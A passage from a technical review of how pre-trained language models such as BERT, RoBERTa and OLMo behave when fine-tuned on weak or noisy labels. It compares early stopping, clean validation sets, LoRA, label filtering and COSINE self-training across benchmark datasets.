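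OLMo's checkpoints come from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as amount of text. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more text a model had been trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models pre-trained on more text. Springer and colleagues call this pattern progressive sensitivity.

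The explanation uses a small linear network whose output is the product of two weight matrices. During pre-training, the network learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But noise in one matrix is multiplied by the weights in the other, so each new feature also gives the noise another way to affect the output. In the simplest case, this adds an error of Nσ, where N grows with the size of the noise. Learning the feature therefore reduces the total error only if σ is greater than N. The table uses invented feature strengths and N = 1.5.

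| Strength of the new feature | Error removed | Error added by noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.5 |

All four features improve the undisturbed network, but only the first two improve the disturbed one, and the other two make it worse. The researchers prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task needs sufficiently different features. Penalizing movement away from the pre-trained weights delays the damage, but the model then learns the new task less well.

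Springer and colleagues did not test wrong labels, so the effect on the early lead can only be inferred. The lead depends on pre-trained features that let a model recognise the correct label before it has learned the rule. If each update disturbs these features more in a heavily pre-trained model, the lead might end sooner. One of their results is fairly close to the weak-label experiment, since both use the question-type task TREC. Small models with very long pre-training did worse at the task itself, even with the best learning rate and correct labels.

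RoBERTa-base also gives reason to doubt that this sensitivity matters much for weak labels. Its developers list 500,000 updates, each with about 8,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. Counting repeated text, this comes to around 2 trillion tokens, or some 17,000 per parameter. That is far past the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to get worse, yet RoBERTa-base took an early lead. The comparison is loose because RoBERTa-base was trained to fill in missing tokens and went over its corpus many times.

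More text can also fail to help for less regular reasons. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3 checkpoints, one that had done consistently well on their tests of shallow patterns and one that had done consistently badly, and fine-tuned both on mathematics. The better checkpoint, trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, then scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions, while the other, trained on 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8%. The better checkpoint also outscored the final model. They had chosen these two checkpoints because they differed, so the scores of a typical pair would probably be closer.

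### Three models with flipped sentiment labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, a 2026 comparison of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 on Yelp reviews, seems at first to show that more pre-training text makes a model less resistant to noise. The table lists its accuracies next to the amount of text each model was pre-trained on. The amount for Llama-2 comes from Springer and colleagues, and the amount for Qwen2 comes from Qwen's developers. The amount for GPT-2 is an estimate from its 40 gigabytes of web text, using the same ratio of words to gigabytes as for RoBERTa.

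| Model | Parameters | Pre-training text | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | about 8 billion words | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | about 1.8 trillion tokens | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | about 12 trillion tokens | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |

Qwen2 was pre-trained on the most text and also lost the most, but Llama-2 lost less than GPT-2 despite being pre-trained on over a hundred times as much text. The losses therefore don't consistently rise or fall with the amount of text. They don't follow model size either, because the smallest model lost the second most.

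The number of tokens per parameter fits slightly better. Qwen2 has about 24,000 and Llama-2 has roughly 260, so the sensitivity Springer and colleagues describe could have contributed to Qwen2's collapse. But Qwen2 had the highest score of the three with clean labels, so any such sensitivity did not stop it from learning the task.

An appendix in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* makes all these readings doubtful. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 run at 40% noise with three other random seeds, which change the order of the training data and the starting values of the add-on modules. The model scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Its average over all four runs is 73%, slightly less than GPT-2's score from a single run. With chance differences this large possible, one run per model can't establish a ranking.

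(A score of 27.2% is well below guessing on a task with two classes. The models write their answer as text, so this one may have learned the flipped labels or may often have written something that was not a label.)

The flipped labels were apparently not chosen at random either. For GPT-2 at 40% noise, the appendix reports 75.5% when the researchers flipped the labels of training reviews with a large estimated influence on the model, and 82.3% when they picked the reviews at random. The main results include the 75.5% figure. If the researchers estimated influence separately for each model, the three models trained on different errors.

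The method of fine-tuning seems to matter less. GPT-2 scored 73.9% when the researchers trained only small add-on modules, as they did for the other two models, and 75.5% when they trained all its parameters. But they used different batch sizes and learning rates for the three models, so three passes over the 10,000 reviews took about 940 updates for GPT-2, 375 for Qwen2 and 1,875 for Llama-2. The reported scores come after those three passes, with no sign of early stopping. Any of the models could have been far more accurate earlier in training, and the final scores would not show it.

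## Using the early lead in practice

A model that is briefly more accurate than its weak labels is useful only if training stops before it learns their errors. Finding that point requires measuring accuracy during training. Held-out examples with noisy labels work if the label errors are random, but not if they follow a rule. A few dozen clean labels are enough in both cases, though they are often more useful as training data.

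### Choosing when to stop

Suppose the validation labels contain the same uniform random noise as the training labels, with k classes and noise level ε. A model whose true accuracy is a then agrees with the noisy validation labels at an average rate of

noisy score = ε/(k − 1) + a × [1 − εk/(k − 1)]

The bracket is positive when ε is below (k − 1)/k. The checkpoint with the highest noisy score is then usually the most accurate. With four classes and 40% noise, the bracket is 0.47, so a difference of 5 points in true accuracy appears as 2.3 points. At 70% noise, it appears as only 0.3 points, which sampling error can easily hide.

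Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues measured how much BERT's performance on AGNews drops when a noisy validation set replaces a clean one. The drop was 0.1 points at 40% noise, 0.6 at 60% and 2.0 at 70%. They conclude that a noisy validation set is often sufficient.

This argument fails when the labels come from rules. If the same rules label the validation set, a model scores higher when it repeats their errors and lower when it corrects them. In the earlier IMDb example, the good model's accuracy on clean labels fell from 86% to 77% while its accuracy on weak labels rose from 80% to 93%, so choosing a version by its score on weakly labelled validation data would select the later, worse one.

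Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested this on their eight datasets with plain fine-tuning and four methods designed for weak labels. They either chose each model's settings and stopping point using clean or weak validation labels, or skipped validation and drew five sets of settings at random. All five methods beat the weak labels when validated on clean labels, but barely beat them when validated on weak ones. The models chosen with weak validation labels were also no better than those with random settings. The researchers acknowledge that someone who already knows the share of wrong labels could use it to choose some of the settings.

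The clean validation set can be small. The benchmark supplies up to 12,000 examples per dataset, but the gains mostly levelled off at around 30 per class, or 200 sentences for name-finding tasks. On IMDb, however, most methods kept improving with more examples. With 30 per class, IMDb has only 60 validation reviews. An accuracy of 85% measured on that many has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a lead of a few points is hard to detect.

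### Training on the clean examples

Someone who has clean examples can also train on them. Zhu, Shen and colleagues compared this with COSINE, a method from *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2020) that was among the best on the benchmark. They trained COSINE on all the weak labels and used the clean examples only for validation. They trained the competing models on the clean examples alone, for 6,000 steps with no early stopping.

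COSINE, which trains on weak labels, did better than a model trained only on clean examples when there were fewer than five of these per class. With ten per class, the clean-only model did better on three of the four text classification tasks. On the relation tasks, it took 10 to 20 per class to beat COSINE. For recognising names, 50 clean sentences were enough on CoNLL-03, while OntoNotes took 400, which is only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE used.

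Practitioners can also combine the two kinds of label by fine-tuning a model on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. In the 2023 paper, this second phase let plain fine-tuning match or beat COSINE and another elaborate method. Plain fine-tuning also took less computing time. Its first phase on AGNews ran for 0.2 hours, compared with 0.6 for COSINE and 2.0 for the other method.

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of RoBERTa with plain fine-tuning. They used the clean examples to decide when to stop training the "weak only" models.

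| Dataset | Clean examples per class | Clean only | Weak only | Weak, then clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 5 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 |
| AGNews | 50 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| IMDb | 5 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| IMDb | 50 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Yelp | 5 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 |
| Yelp | 50 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| TREC | 5 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 |
| TREC | 50 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 5 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 |
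| ChemProt | 50 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| SemEval | 5 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| SemEval | about 20 (all available) | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

With five clean examples per class, the weak labels are clearly worth having. With 50 they add almost nothing on AGNews, Yelp and TREC. Zhu, Shen and colleagues likewise found a benefit of less than 1% on six of their eight datasets at that point. (On AGNews and IMDb, the second phase with only five examples per class lowered the score, but the results varied by 3 to 5 points between runs.)

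Zhu, Shen and colleagues found that training on the clean examples last usually worked better than adding them to the weak training set or filling half of every batch with them. Ten clean reviews among 20,000 weakly labelled ones have almost no influence, and in the mixed batches the model keeps learning the rule behind the weak labels from the other half.

### Clean examples that contradict the rules

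How much clean examples help depends partly on how often their clean and weak labels agree. Zhu, Shen and colleagues varied the agreement ratio, the share of clean examples whose clean label matches their weak label, while keeping the number of examples fixed. The final score was best at a ratio of around 50% and fell substantially above 70%. With no agreeing examples, the results were still decent on most datasets, though not on TREC.

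The two-feature model of training on keyword labels gives a reason. Suppose a model has learned the rule completely, so that its weight on the truth, A, is 0 and its weight on the rule, B, is 1. It now trains on clean labels. Let q be the correlation between truth and rule in the clean sample, which is twice the agreement ratio minus one. The weights then change at these rates:

- dA/dt = Lg(1 − A − qB)
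- dB/dt = Ls(q − qA − B)

If every clean example agrees with the rule, q is 1 and both rates are zero, because the model already predicts all these labels. The table gives the outcome for other ratios, with the same strengths as before (Lg = 1 for the truth and Ls = 0.1 for the rule).

| Agreement ratio | Time until the model corrects the rule's errors | Final weight on the truth | Final weight on the rule |
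|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 74% | 5.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | never | 0 | 1 |

A sample in which the rule's label is always wrong works fastest here, but it is risky because a model can fit it by reversing the rule. If the rule is ten times as strong as the truth, rather than a tenth as strong, the final weights are 0.18 and −0.82, and the model is wrong on every text that the rule labels correctly. Something like this may have happened on TREC, although with six classes a rule has no single opposite.

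In a random sample, the agreement ratio is the accuracy of the weak labels. On AGNews, SemEval, IMDb and Yelp, this accuracy is above the level at which the benefit drops. An annotator with time for 50 reviews might therefore do better to look for likely errors, such as reviews on which the labelling functions disagree or an early-stopped model confidently contradicts the weak label. Zhu, Shen and colleagues didn't test this, since they built their samples from examples whose clean and weak labels they already knew. A sample of likely errors would be useless for measuring accuracy, so the validation examples should still be random.

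### Tasks with many classes or specialist text

*Stronger Than You Think* is a reply to the 2023 paper. Zhang, Cai and colleagues reproduced its results but argue that the usual datasets are too easy, with few classes, balanced labels and carelessly written rules. Their benchmark, BOXWRENCH, has five tasks:

- Banking77, questions to a bank sorted into 77 intents.
- Amazon31, product reviews sorted into 31 categories.
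- MASSIVE, requests to a voice assistant in many languages, with 18 or 60 intents.
- ChemProt, with improved rules.
- Claude9, sentences from terms of service, with eight kinds of unfair clause and a ninth class that holds over 90% of the sentences.

They measure the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on those labels alone matches the best model that also used weak labels. On four of the six older datasets it is below 200. On Banking77 and Amazon31 it is above 1,000, and on Claude9 the 200 available clean labels were not enough to reach it.

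The table shows how large the advantage is before and near that point. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Claude9, where they are F1 averaged over the classes.

| Task | Clean labels | Clean labels per class (average) | Weak, then clean | Clean only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 125 | 2 | 66.7 | 37.8 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 13 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 12 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
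| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 187 | 79.2 | 79.0 |
| MASSIVE, 18 intents | 127 | 7 | 81.1 | 75.3 |
| MASSIVE, 18 intents | 1,016 | 56 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | 100 | 10 | 62.5 | 50.4 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | 803 | 80 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| Claude9 | 50 | 6 | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 22 | 58.2 | 34.7 |

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels on Banking77 is about 13 per class, close to the ten per class at which clean labels overtook COSINE in 2023. On Amazon31, weak labels stay ahead almost indefinitely, but by very little. Claude9 is the strongest case for weak labels, because most types of unfair clause appear only a few times in a random sample of 200 sentences, and a rule can find more examples.

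Better rules also helped. The old ChemProt functions looked for strings such as "not", which also occurs in "notable". Zhang, Cai and colleagues fixed such matches, dropped unreliable keywords and made some rules depend on how far apart the chemical and the protein are. Precision rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover point measured in F1 rose from about 800 labels to 1,600. The researchers used 250 cleanly labelled examples per task to write or revise most of the rules. The crossover points don't count these examples.

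Rules can also be reused in another language. Zhang, Cai and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English, applied the English rules, and trained Chinese and Japanese models on the resulting labels. The crossover points were above 1,000. For Norwegian, they assumed only a fifth of the unlabelled requests were available and replaced the rest with translated English ones. The crossover point was above 1,500.

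They also asked GPT-4o to label the texts directly. It did poorly on Claude9 and ChemProt and well on Amazon31, whose reviews it may have seen in training. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison could well favour a current language model on all of these tasks.

### Training fewer parameters

A model with less capacity to memorize individual labels might keep its early lead without training being stopped early. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning limits that capacity by freezing the pre-trained weights and training a small number of others. LoRA, a common method, updates each chosen weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, determines how complex the update can be.

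*Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2024) compares this with full fine-tuning of BERT on film reviews in five sentiment classes. The table shows results with 60% of the labels wrong, either at random or in a way that depends on the text. With clean labels, both methods score about 53.5%.

| Wrong labels | Method | Peak accuracy | Average over the last passes |
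|---|---|---|---|
| random | full fine-tuning | 47.9 | 35.5 |
| random | LoRA | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| dependent on the text | full fine-tuning | 44.8 | 38.9 |
| dependent on the text | LoRA | 44.2 | 39.8 |

For random errors, LoRA works nearly as well as stopping training at the right time. It hardly raises the peak, but it prevents most of the later fall. When the errors depend on the text, it prevents a loss of less than one point at 60% noise and three points at 40%. These errors follow a rule that takes little capacity to learn, so limiting capacity does not stop the model from learning it. LoRA also had more trouble fitting the correct labels when wrong ones were present.

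Steele (2026) proves in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* that an update of rank r to a d × k matrix can't fit every possible labelling once the number of examples exceeds r(d + k − r). For one 768 × 768 matrix, the size used in BERT-base, and rank 8, the limit is 12,224 examples. LoRA usually updates dozens of matrices, whose limits add up to hundreds of thousands of examples, so for most datasets the theorem probably isn't what prevents memorisation. Steele also derives a formula in which the best rank falls as noise rises, but the effect is small. Going from no noise to 40% noise lowers the best rank by about 11% if the task has a smoothness of 1, the low end of the range Steele considers typical.

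The same paper uses the difference in capacity to find wrong labels. Two LoRA updates of different rank train on the same data, and a label that only the larger one has fitted is probably wrong. This method detected wrong labels on AGNews with an F1 of 91.1%. It assumes that wrong labels have to be memorised one at a time, so it should miss those produced by a keyword rule that both updates can learn.

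### Filtering the weak labels

The loss-based detector that worked well on random errors in CoNLL-03 is one of many such filters. Another is co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each picks the lowest-loss examples for the other to learn from. Kim and colleagues report that, with 60% random errors, co-teaching raised the peak of full fine-tuning from 47.9% to 50.1% and the late average from 35.5% to 46.1%.

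When Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues trained BERT on labels from rules, co-teaching lowered its accuracy from 64.7% to 61.4% on Yorùbá headlines and from 47.0% to 31.7% on Hausa, even though they gave the method the true error rate. A filter that keeps low-loss examples can keep errors the model has already learned and remove correct labels.

Kim and colleagues' own method, CleaR, uses the loss more cautiously. It estimates the probability that each label is right, and in every layer sends the example through the trainable module with roughly that probability. An example with a doubtful label therefore trains fewer modules on average but is never discarded. For text-dependent errors at 60% noise, CleaR raised LoRA's peak from 44.2% to 46.5% and its late average from 39.8% to 44.8%. However, these errors were simulated and may be less regular than the errors a keyword list makes.

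Another filter compares each text's weak label with the labels of similar texts. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) represent each text by the output of a pre-trained model and link it to its 20 nearest neighbours. Each neighbour with a different weak label counts against the text, and closer neighbours count more. They compare the total with what random labels would give, rank the texts by the result, and train only on the highest-ranked ones.

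This improved accuracy in 61 of 70 combinations of dataset, model and method for merging the rules' votes, and the average gain over all 70 was 3.65 points. Choosing the share of texts to keep adds a setting that needs clean validation labels, but 100 labels in total were enough. Replacing the suspicious labels with those of neighbouring texts mostly failed. If the rules are usually wrong in some region, the neighbours' labels are usually wrong too, and relabelling spreads the error.

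Large language models can now do the checking. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes passages that mention a dataset and a frontier model accepts or rejects each one in context. Its developers keep a set of human labels for the final evaluation, which is sensible because language models also make systematic errors.

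*Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is right, based on the teacher's internal activity. On questions about world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained only on the answers predicted to be right did as well as students trained on true labels, and sometimes better. Weak-to-strong training usually gives much worse results. But the small network needs labelled examples of a related kind, and the method can't be used when the weak teacher is a keyword rule, which has no internal activity.

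### Self-training with COSINE

COSINE is designed to extend the early lead by replacing the weak labels. It first fine-tunes a model on them and stops early. The model then labels all the texts, including those that no rule matched, and trains on the labels it is most confident about. A contrastive term in the loss pulls together the internal representations of texts with the same new label and pushes apart those with different labels. Another term discourages overconfidence. The model relabels the texts at intervals as training continues.

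Training the model again on its own confident predictions can reinforce its errors, because some of those predictions may be wrong. The result depends heavily on stopping the first phase while the model is still more accurate than the rules that produced the weak labels.

Yu and colleagues reported large gains over plain fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base. The table compares their results with those of Lang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same model and used the full clean validation set to decide when to stop training.

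| Dataset | Plain (Yu) | Plain, clean validation (Lang) | Neighbour filter (Lang) | COSINE (Yu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 82.3 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| IMDb | 72.6 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Yelp | 74.9 | 88.5 | 95.2 | 96.0 |
| TREC | 62.3 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 82.6 |
| ChemProt | 44.8 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 54.4 |

On the first four datasets, the accuracy of Yu and colleagues' plain models is within two points of the weak labels' accuracy, as if the models had learned the rules and lost any lead. The other plain models are up to 14 points better. Much of COSINE's apparent gain may therefore come from comparing it with models that trained for too long, although the two papers may also differ in their rules and settings. On TREC, COSINE still has a large advantage.

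Newer results are less favourable. In the BOXWRENCH tests, COSINE did slightly worse on Amazon31 and Banking77 than training on the clean labels alone, and slightly better on Claude9. Zhang, Cai and colleagues found no consistent improvement over plain fine-tuning on the majority vote.

### Using a model with more pre-training instead

Lang and colleagues ran the same experiments with BERT, which was pre-trained on roughly a tenth as much text as RoBERTa, so their results allow a rough comparison between switching to a model with more pre-training and the other remedies. The last column, from Zhang, Cai and colleagues, shows RoBERTa after a second phase of training on 50 clean examples per class (about 20 for SemEval).

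| Dataset | BERT | BERT with neighbour filter | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, then clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 78.3 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 88.9 |
| Yelp | 86.9 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 94.3 |
| AGNews | 86.6 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| SemEval | 85.2 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 91.6 |
| TREC | 66.8 | 71.8 | 67.6 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 57.4 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 73.7 |

On IMDb, switching from BERT to the better pre-trained RoBERTa improved the score more than twice as much as the filter did, and brought it close to the result with clean examples. On the other datasets, the switch added less than two points. Neither RoBERTa nor the filter made up for the errors in the rules on TREC and ChemProt, where clean examples raised RoBERTa's score by 23 and 17 points. TREC's rules rely heavily on question words such as "where" and "who", which any pre-trained model recognises easily, so more pre-training may do little to make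 the true pattern easier to learn than these words. RoBERTa's training also differed from BERT's in other ways, so even the gain on IMDb may not be due to the amount of text alone.

More pre-training can replace noise-handling methods when the label errors are random. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues cite a 30% improvement from noise-handling on an older convolutional text classifier. When BERT was trained on AGNews with 40% random label noise, the best of four such methods scored 92.5%, compared with 92.4% for plain fine-tuning with early stopping on noisy labels.

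Pre-training on more text can't replace clean validation labels when the errors follow a rule, because a validation set labelled by the rules won't show the early lead, however long or large it is. It also can't help much when the labels match some error more often than they match the truth, as in the Hausa class "Nigeria", because even a perfect understanding of the text doesn't reveal which of the two the labels were meant to express.

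For specialist tasks, the kind of pre-training text may matter more than the amount. Lang and colleagues filtered weak labels for biomedical abstracts using representations from either BERT or BioBERT, a version of BERT with further pre-training on biomedical text. A BERT trained on the selected labels reached an F1 of 59.6 when BERT's representations were used for filtering and 61.1 when BioBERT's were used, compared with 58.2 with no filter. On IMDb, representations from a BERT that had already learned sentiment from another set of film reviews raised the filtered result from 81.9% to 87.2%, about as high as RoBERTa scored without a filter.
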